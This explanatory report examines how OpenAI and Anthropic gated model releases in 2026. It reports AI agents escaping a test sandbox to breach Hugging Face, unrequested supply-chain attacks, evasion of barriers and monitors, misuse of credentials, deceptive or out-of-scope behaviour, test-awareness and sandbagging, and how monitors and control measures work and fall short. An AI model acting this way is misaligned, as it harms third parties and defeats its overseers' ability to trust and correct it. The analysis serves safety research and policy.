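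The terms of access greatly affected which requests Astra would complete. With standard safeguards, it completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. Its completion rate for authorised practice attacks rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with this access, it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests that went beyond the programme's purpose. The Critical rating applied to the underlying model, so it stayed the same even though the model's usefulness for writing exploits varied widely with access.

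A second monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, and can pause or end a task. It runs alongside the model instead of approving each step, so some damage may occur before it reacts. With some types of developer access, it can send alerts but cannot stop the task. Astra was also better than Sol at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning when OpenAI told it to evade a monitor. Monitors that could also see its actions did better in most tests.

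Such monitoring takes a lot of extra computing. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new internal monitoring system at about 20%. OpenAI had used the system on all of Astra's work with tools since 7 August.

### Two tests of whether Astra stays within its task

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack systems it had no permission to touch. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, and hid a second copy of the answer in the software that ran the test. A model could then cheat by breaking into that software, as OpenAI's agents had done on a larger scale in July. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the software in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never tried to attack it. Astra solved the assigned problem without cheating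 in 1.3% of runs.

On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, the UK AI Security Institute reported a much less reassuring result. It had tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The simulated victims were maintainers of open-source software, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on, so the damage can spread to everyone who installs it.

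Astra therefore behaved better than Sol in one test and worse in the other. The tests used different kinds of targets. OpenAI planted its target inside the test equipment, where an attack was plainly a way to cheat. Astra's training had penalised cheating in other tasks, though OpenAI had not trained it on this particular trap. The institute's targets were third parties that a model might attack to reach its goal. The missing classifiers do not explain the difference in results, because OpenAI also ran its test without active cyber safeguards.

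The two figures also count different things. OpenAI counted attempts, which reflect a model's willingness to attack. The institute's figure of 29.2% counts completed attacks, so it depends on skill as well:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success after an attempt)

In a hypothetical case, both models attempt the attack in 35% of runs, and Astra succeeds in 83% of its attempts and Sol in 18%. The attack would then succeed in about 29% of Astra's runs and 6% of Sol's, close to the real results, even though the models were equally willing to attempt it. The institute's result therefore does not prove that Astra is less well behaved than Sol. It does show that Astra can do more harm when it goes outside its task, which matters more to a potential victim.

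OpenAI had warned against reading too much into the zero, and its other tests found some misbehaviour. In office tasks where Astra met a warning or a denied request, it looked for a way around the barrier 19% of the time, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and recorded 34 severe flags for misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Socket notes that in one flagged case, Astra took a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 8.8% of these replays, compared with 2.6% for Sol, so some of its good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

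Unrequested attacks have also happened outside simulations. The UK AI Security Institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations. Nearly all the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and none came from Astra.

The institute's result means that the release gate depends heavily on the classifiers and monitors, because the model's training alone did not keep it within its task in every setting. OpenAI could still defend the release, since its customers receive Astra only with the classifiers on, but the public learned of the institute's result only after the launch.

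### The claim that Astra was AGI

The AGI label came with a score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results on release day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each result used a different harness, the software that passes the puzzles to the model and manages what it can remember.

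| Harness | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with memory-management features that OpenAI designed | 99.9% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". This claim about a test is narrower than a claim that Astra is AGI. The Spanish newspaper Expansión went further with an article headlined *AGI has arrived* (2026), though it also reported that Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, disputed the description. ARC Prize said that it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

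Someone who wants to know what Astra can do with the best available harness may reasonably prefer the 99.9% score, and OpenAI also tries to measure dangerous abilities under those conditions. The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models. If a company had promised to restrict any model that scored above 90%, whether the promise applied would have depended on which harness the company chose.

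The AGI label is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that Astra did not reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. That threshold describes a model that helps as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, and an AGI should probably reach it. Astra scored 78% on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. This was a clear improvement on Sol but still below the indicative threshold.

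No known release decision followed from the AGI claim. The framework mentions AGI as part of OpenAI's mission, but not in any of its thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, covers Astra's cyber rating, its resistance to jailbreaks and the monitoring of its behaviour, but does not mention AGI. OpenAI's written release requirements would have been the same even if ARC Prize had endorsed the AGI label.

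A release rule based on general intelligence might also have restricted Astra, since the model was unusually strong in many areas, but OpenAI would not have learned from it which abilities to limit. Because the finding was specific to cybersecurity, the company could sell Astra for writing and office work while reserving exploit development for people it had vetted.

### Two more Critical models on different terms

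OpenAI's next Critical-rated releases show that the rating does not determine who gets a model. In late October, the company released GPT-6.1 Terra, which operates desktop software. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* reports that all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users received it, along with developers. It cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI gave copying details from invoices into accounting software as an example of suitable work.

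OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber to find and exploit software flaws, and gave it the same Critical rating. On 5 November, it released the model to a small group of vetted customers in Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised attacks and exploit development. It planned to give the programme's other approved customers access over the following weeks. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity, and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

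| Model | Cyber rating | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | General customers with full safeguards, and testers for advanced cyber work |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Critical | Most paying ChatGPT users and developers, with Astra's protections |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Selected customers of Daybreak Red |

These choices are consistent with a gate based on risk after safeguards. Terra refuses most of the work that GPT-6 Cyber is built for, so OpenAI can release it to far more people. But a wide, cheap release also gives attackers many more chances to test the safeguards. This raises the number of attempts in Anterola and colleagues' formula, so OpenAI must keep the chance of success very low to compensate. A jailbreak that worked reliably on Terra could give Critical abilities to anyone with a subscription.

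The rating also became less distinctive. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by the end of October it was selling a Critical model for routine paperwork.

### A top rating that did not stop a release

A critic could reasonably ask what purpose a Critical rating serves if OpenAI can launch a model two days after assigning it. The framework describes such models as a severe danger that calls for "extreme caution". Astra nevertheless reached customers less than four weeks after OpenAI first raised the possibility of a Critical rating, and two other Critical models followed within about two months.

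OpenAI did most of the work on safeguards before the formal rating. It acted on the first warning in August, as its rules require when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. By September, it had restricted internal use, retrained Astra's refusals, added new monitoring and arranged separate access for defenders. These measures used computing power and made Astra less useful to some legitimate customers.

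On 22 September, OpenAI released two smaller models from the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and treated both as High in cybersecurity. It gave them the safeguards it had used for their GPT-5.6 counterparts, not the full set it had built for Astra. The stronger protections therefore followed the cybersecurity rating rather than the model generation, although the two models were also less capable than Astra overall.

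The objection is stronger against the rule on development. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, it paused only the work that did not yet meet its new controls. That may have complied with the promise, since OpenAI had not yet confirmed the rating, and the framework does not require it to publish the standard. The Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership had an internal Safeguards Report when they approved the launch, but the public saw only a summary. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI set the standard before testing Astra against it, or made Astra's safeguards the standard because they were the ones available.

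A published update to the framework would have helped settle this, and OpenAI had expected to produce one before it reached Critical. According to Constantin, the company said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework because the existing version no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, it rated Astra under the old version. In late October, Help Net Security still cited the April 2025 version when explaining Terra's rating.

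OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes new practices. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The company has also introduced safety cases and asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. The framework has the Safety Advisory Group review every covered release, but the November post says only that OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. This looser wording could be careless phrasing rather than a change of policy. OpenAI does not appear to have published the full rewrite by then, so the public rules for its most dangerous models still dated from before it had such models.

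## GPT-6.1 Astra, held back for its behaviour

In the same autumn that OpenAI released its three Critical-rated models, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model had fallen short in tests of honesty and of staying within the task it was given.

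### What OpenAI said and what the press added

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to The Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor in two unidentified safety evaluations. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in being less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task became difficult, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised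 actions.

Unattributed accounts added that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, and relied on external tools when that was unsafe. This fits what Jain said. But "deceptive" could mean a deliberate lie or a careless summary of unfinished work, and the press accounts contain no scores to show which is meant. In early November, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol but not GPT-6.1 Astra.

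### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance, whereas behaviour evaluations measure what it tends to do. In a behaviour evaluation, for example, a tester might tell a coding agent not to change a company's live database, then ask it to fix a bug when the fastest fix is to change that database.

Capability tests and behaviour tests need different methods. To establish a capability, testers can remove the model's refusals, allow it many attempts and treat a single success as proof. To assess behaviour, they have to test the version that customers will use and estimate how often it fails. Suppose a model never exceeds its permissions in 300 test tasks. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would complete all 300 without a failure about 5% of the time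 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If customers gave it a million tasks a day, it might exceed its permissions in 10,000 of them.

Long tasks make this harder. A model with a 0.1% chance of overstepping at each step has about a 5% chance of doing so at least once in 50 steps and a 63% chance in 1,000. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described this problem in July. Persistence helped one of OpenAI's models solve hard problems, but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. During limited use by staff, the model failed in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access. Before restoring it, OpenAI built new evaluations from those failures and trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found that its models were worse at this over long tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra's extra persistence may have caused similar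 trouble, which would explain the trade-off that Jain described.

The table below separates ability from reliability.

| | Usually stays within its task and reports honestly | Often does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Able to cause severe harm** | GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's tests | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| **Not able to** | A simple customer-service chatbot | A weak coding assistant that claims to have run tests it skipped |

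A capability gate only distinguishes the top row from the bottom one. If GPT-6.1 Astra was about as capable as the model it was meant to succeed, the gate would have required the same safeguards for both. OpenAI had already built those safeguards, so it could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with them.

The columns are less distinct than the rows. GPT-6 Astra is in the left column because of its results in OpenAI's tests, but the UK AI Security Institute found that it carried out unrequested attacks in simulations. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the model sometimes concluded that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway. The institute cautioned that the model's awareness that it was in a simulation might have influenced some of this behaviour.

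### The Hugging Face incident

A release gate applies when a company is about to release a model, so it can't prevent harm the model does before then. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. AI agents running on the models got out and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. More than 1,000 agents were involved.

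The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. It would therefore never have reached a release gate. The agents escaped during a capability evaluation, the kind of test that release gates depend on. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, which means that the models it was testing had weaker protections.

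OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop them. However, OpenAI already knew what had happened when it built the system, and monitoring can fail in a new situation.

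The incident also contributed to a series of pauses. Several affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

| Dates in 2026 | What OpenAI paused | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical |
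| From 7 August | Work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet new security controls | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical rating |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | It wanted safer training environments and more evidence of good behaviour |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent in training had reached the internet |

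In the September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. The incident involved a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI had separate reasons for shelving Astra and for pausing training, although it announced both within a few days.

By August, the stricter security requirements had caused significant costs and delays to research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A capability finding contributed to the August pauses, whereas in September OpenAI stopped work on its best models for 11 days because of something a model had done.

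### Reviews before release

The two safety reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November separate three stages in a model's life.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | They train and test it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff use it for real work outside those environments | The model's alignment, misuse classifiers and monitoring |
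| External release | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of suspicious use |

OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and has a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

The first review matters most for the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. A model in internal use can reach the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's source code, so a badly behaved one could do serious damage without being released. Before allowing internal use, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around restrictions, and it replays past coding work to see how the model acts. It also tests monitorability, which is how easily a monitor can tell what a model is doing. OpenAI has since proposed monitorability as the main criterion for crossing a first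 shared limit on AI capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Before external release, OpenAI runs more behaviour tests and automated attacks, follows up on alerts from internal use, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. If the evidence is insufficient at any stage, it may stop training or withhold the model. GPT-6.1 Astra predates the published process, but its failure is the kind that the second review is meant to catch.

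### How a safety case works

OpenAI also wants developers to support such decisions with safety cases, which argue from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

A simple case for GPT-6.1 Astra might begin with the claim that the model is safe enough to work for customers in Codex. Three further claims would support it:

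1. The model stays within the permission it has.
2. It reports accurately what it has done.
3. If it oversteps, the monitoring stops it before it causes serious harm.

Behaviour tests would provide evidence for the first two claims, and simulated incidents would provide it for the third. Jain's criticisms undermine the first two claims. The case would then depend entirely on monitoring, and a careful reviewer would reject it.

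Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, is examining four real claims of this type at OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists them: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, strong tests do not provoke subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence from training and daily use can expose a problem that the tests missed.

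OpenAI is still far from this standard. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines OpenAI published that day apply only to reinforcement learning.

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without the method's most important feature. In other industries, engineers develop a safety case from the start of a design until the system is retired. Most safety cases for AI are instead arguments that a finished model is safe to deploy because testers found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. OpenAI's attention to training partly answers this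 criticism.

They also warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision managers have already made. OpenAI runs this risk because it both writes the cases and decides whether to accept them. In November it agreed to let four outside organisations examine its work: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, during which Transluce staff will study how well OpenAI's behaviour evaluations capture deception and manipulation. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

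### When a model recognises the test

A behaviour test is misleading if the model acts differently because it suspects it is being tested. Transformer raised this concern about GPT-6 Astra, which might have behaved well in order to pass OpenAI's evaluations.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compares how six models responded to warnings during long tasks in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of real Codex use. All six respected warnings less often in the test, the opposite of what critics had feared. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were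 being tested.

Success depended on what a model thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions succeeded in only 22.8%, probably because they took the warning for an attacker's trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the right purpose raised the success rate substantially, and stating the wrong one lowered it substantially.

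A developer could therefore misjudge a model in either direction. Suppose two models act identically whenever they make the same guess about a test's purpose, but one guesses correctly 60% of the time and the other 30%. If each otherwise makes the wrong guess above, the study's success rates would give them scores of about 46% and 34%. The developer might hold back the second model for bad behaviour when it was only worse at guessing. GPT-6.1 Astra's two low scores could include this kind of error. Even so, a customer should not have to rely on a model that heeds warnings only when it correctly guesses the reason for them.

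Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample. They also counted test awareness from what the models wrote, so they would have missed a model that suspected a test without mentioning it.

The problem is likely to grow. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, explains the limits of fixed tests. Stronger models notice small inconsistencies in simulated tools, Infobae reports, so a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. OpenAI therefore also monitors real use and gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. These agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, and models that had fabricated records without telling the user. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports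 that OpenAI's September guidelines for training recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting levels that block further progress.

Models can also distort capability tests by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, but that can only lower a score, so a high score is still good evidence of danger. A high score on a behaviour test is weaker evidence of safety, because the model might have behaved well because it recognised the test. Developers can therefore justify holding a model back for its behaviour more easily than they can justify clearing it.

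### Whether behaviour is the stricter gate

OpenAI's decisions in autumn 2026 suggest that behaviour has become a stricter release gate than capability. Three models were released despite a Critical rating. GPT-6 Cyber went to vetted customers, but GPT-6.1 Astra was not released even to them. Part of the reason may be that restricting access works much better against misuse than against misbehaviour. Vetting keeps a dangerous tool away from criminals, but it does not help an honest customer whose agent exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did.

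The alternative view is that behaviour matters only because domain capability has raised the stakes. OpenAI gave this reason when it released GPT-6 Astra, saying that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause serious harm without any malicious user and so needs a very high standard of alignment. The expected harm is the chance that a model oversteps multiplied by the damage it could then do, and that damage is greater for a stronger model. GPT-5.6 Sol is the best evidence for this view. In a later OpenAI evaluation, it attacked the test software in more than half of its runs. OpenAI had released Sol before building that test, but a fixed standard for behaviour would have given the company a reason to withdraw the model afterwards.

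The second explanation is better, although "only" overstates it. A coding assistant that claims to have done work it skipped is a bad product even if it cannot hack anything. OpenAI also had a better-behaved model on sale, which made it easier to shelve the new one. The company was under heavy public scrutiny after the summer's incidents as well. If OpenAI held back a much weaker model for the same faults, that would be good evidence for an independent behaviour gate.

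Among OpenAI's 2026 models, GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of an evaluation preventing a release. The evaluation concerned honesty and staying within scope, not a dangerous capability. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for either behaviour, so the "bar" Jain mentioned was outside OpenAI's main written gate. A general intelligence level would not have captured it either.

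## How Anthropic wrote, changed and reviews its thresholds

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under a standard that was not in its main written policy. Anthropic has published its rules since 2023 and keeps the old versions online, so outsiders can compare a threshold's requirements before and after a model came close to it. The changelog attached to version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists nine versions in less than three years.

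| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Set up the AI Safety Levels and promised to pause if safeguards were not ready |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a reasoned case that a model is below each threshold, and added a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two and added one for help to state weapons programmes |
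| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the policy, dropped the promise to pause, and introduced Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and the company's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave an outside trust more say over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
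| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Rewrote the AI research threshold and limited who sees unredacted Risk Reports |

### The promise to pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to pause if safeguards were not ready, and it expected the ASL-3 measures to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. It first applied them 20 months later, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that other companies' language models might pose a catastrophic risk, but that this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

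Anthropic loosened parts of the policy well before the 2026 rewrite. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic argued that the short deadline led to rushed tests and that the science could not yet support a precise margin. Both reasons are plausible, but each time the company responded to a lapse by changing the rule.

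Anthropic dropped a more important promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. In version 1.0, it had committed to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3, so that it would know the next danger sign before a model could reach it. Anthropic explained the change by saying that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into numbered levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Seven weeks later, it released its first model under ASL-3.

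The promise to pause remained after these changes, and version 2.2 made it more specific. If Anthropic could neither meet the ASL-3 security standard for a model nor find an adequate interim measure, it would delete the model's weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place. Anthropic did not have to act on this promise when it launched Opus 4, because the safeguards were ready, and it later removed the promise in version 3.0.

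### The AI research threshold

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more often than any of its other thresholds. The company considers this ability especially dangerous because a model that speeds up AI research could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner.

| Version | What a model, or AI progress, must do to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | No research threshold. A model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help would need ASL-3 |
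| 2.0 | "Significantly advance AI development" |
| 2.1 and 2.2, AI R&D-4 | "Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" |
| 2.1 and 2.2, AI R&D-5 | Cause a dramatic acceleration, with two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in one year |
| 3.0 | "Compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 | The same idea, with a clarification that it means doubling the rate of progress in overall capabilities |
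| 3.4 | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to automated research |

The early versions of the doubling were based on a rough estimate of growth in effective compute. Anthropic multiplied three yearly gains: 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and, by an informal estimate, threefold from improvements made after the main training.

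4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two years at that pace would multiply effective compute by 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. A model would therefore have reached AI R&D-5 if it could increase the effective compute behind the world's best model about a thousandfold in a year.

Version 3.4 has no fixed baseline. Progress must run, or look set to run, at twice the rate that Anthropic would otherwise expect. It must also be twice the fastest rate that the company has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Because yearly gains multiply, doubling the rate means squaring the gain:

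new yearly gain ≥ (baseline yearly gain)²

In Anthropic's example, a baseline of 9× a year becomes 81×. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. It must also be plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

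Under the July revision, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI models doubled the rate of progress only by offsetting a slowdown. Suppose that capabilities have been growing at the equivalent of 9× a year. A chip shortage would have slowed this to 3×, but AI models do so much of the research that growth stays at 9×. Two years of growth at 3× would give 9×, so the models have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without them, but the observed rate has not changed. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may continue, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace.

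That is a sensible way to define a runaway process. But the models in this example would already produce half of all progress in AI and have many chances to tamper with their successors. Anthropic has to address that danger under its separate threshold for sabotage.

### Why Anthropic found the threshold not reached

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Fourteen days later, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 and kept only the higher threshold.

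The change also removed Anthropic's duty to make an "affirmative case", once a model reached AI R&D-4, that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund point this out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment that gives their own views and was published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anthropic kept some of the substance. It had already committed to reports on the risk of sabotage for models clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, and version 3.0 added the sabotage threshold, which the company applied to Claude Mythos Preview in April. But it abolished AI R&D-4 just as it was losing the ability to show that its models were below that threshold.

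Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold because it attributed the faster progress to human researchers. Progress on its capability index had sped up by slightly less than the required doubling or by much more, depending on where the company divided the trend. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached the threshold, in that model's September 2026 system card.

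Better evidence on either part of the test could change that finding. If the acceleration stayed above twofold wherever Anthropic divided the trend, the doubling would be hard to dispute. To attribute it to AI, the company would have to consider the other causes that the policy lists, such as more staff, more computing power and general gains in productivity. If staff and computing power grew at their usual rates while progress doubled, and laboratory records showed that most of the important ideas came from models, the human explanation would look weak. Some of this evidence could come from the central records of AI development that Anthropic is building for safety reasons.

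Anthropic's models would also reach the threshold, regardless of any trend, if Anthropic found that they could do the work of its entire research staff for no more than five times the cost. Google's comparable threshold concerns any one team at Google, so a model could reach that threshold earlier.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives some idea of how far models seemed to be in early 2026 from doubling the pace of AI progress, which would be a 100% speed-up. Opus 4.6's estimate was that it would have sped up progress by about 9%, and GPT-5.4-Pro's estimate was about 30%. Mowshowitz expected the true figure to be higher, and a model's guess about its own usefulness is weak evidence. He also wanted another threshold between Opus 4.6 and the start of runaway progress. Anthropic concedes in version 3.4 that earlier or more measurable thresholds "may be sensible", but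 it has not added any.

Reaching the threshold would not by itself stop a release. Version 2.2 required a model at AI R&D-5 to have at least the ASL-4 security standard, which was meant to keep state-backed thieves from taking its weights. In version 3.4, comparable security is only a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan for this threshold is to pursue ambitious security research, monitor its AI development closely, assess alignment regularly and improve its internal red-teaming.

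### CB-1 and CB-2

In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 with CB-1, the threshold for known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, the threshold for novel ones, and dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. In version 3.4, Anthropic uses only descriptive names for the two thresholds.

| | CB-1, known weapons | CB-2, novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
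| What the model does | Significantly helps them obtain and use a weapon | Takes the place of a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Potentially comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic's plan | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of use, and advise governments on detecting such threats |

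Anthropic no longer has a strong argument that its models are below CB-1. In February 2026, it said that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, although this did not prove that the risk was high. Mowshowitz takes version 3.0 to mean that essentially all future Anthropic models will need ASL-3 protections. The threshold now sets a permanent minimum for safeguards and no longer helps to decide which models need them.

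CB-2 still distinguishes between models. In April, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had not crossed it. Anthropic has since changed the wording. Under version 3.0, a model had to "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 lowered the scale of harm to that of COVID-19, but it also required the model to replace a type of expert so rare that the world may have only a few hundred. A model that halved the time such an expert needed, but could not replace the expert, might have met the old threshold but would probably not meet the new one.

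Anthropic presented the revision as a better match for the threat it was worried about. That may be right, since the new wording describes the obstacle that stops a group that cannot recruit the necessary scientist. The revision took effect 14 days before Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 launched.

### Why version 3.0 replaced the old policy

Anthropic had hoped to use its thresholds to persuade others to act. If a model reached one, the company would add safeguards and use its evidence to argue that other developers and governments should do the same. But Anthropic found its models in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not show whether the risk was low or high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported did not settle the question.

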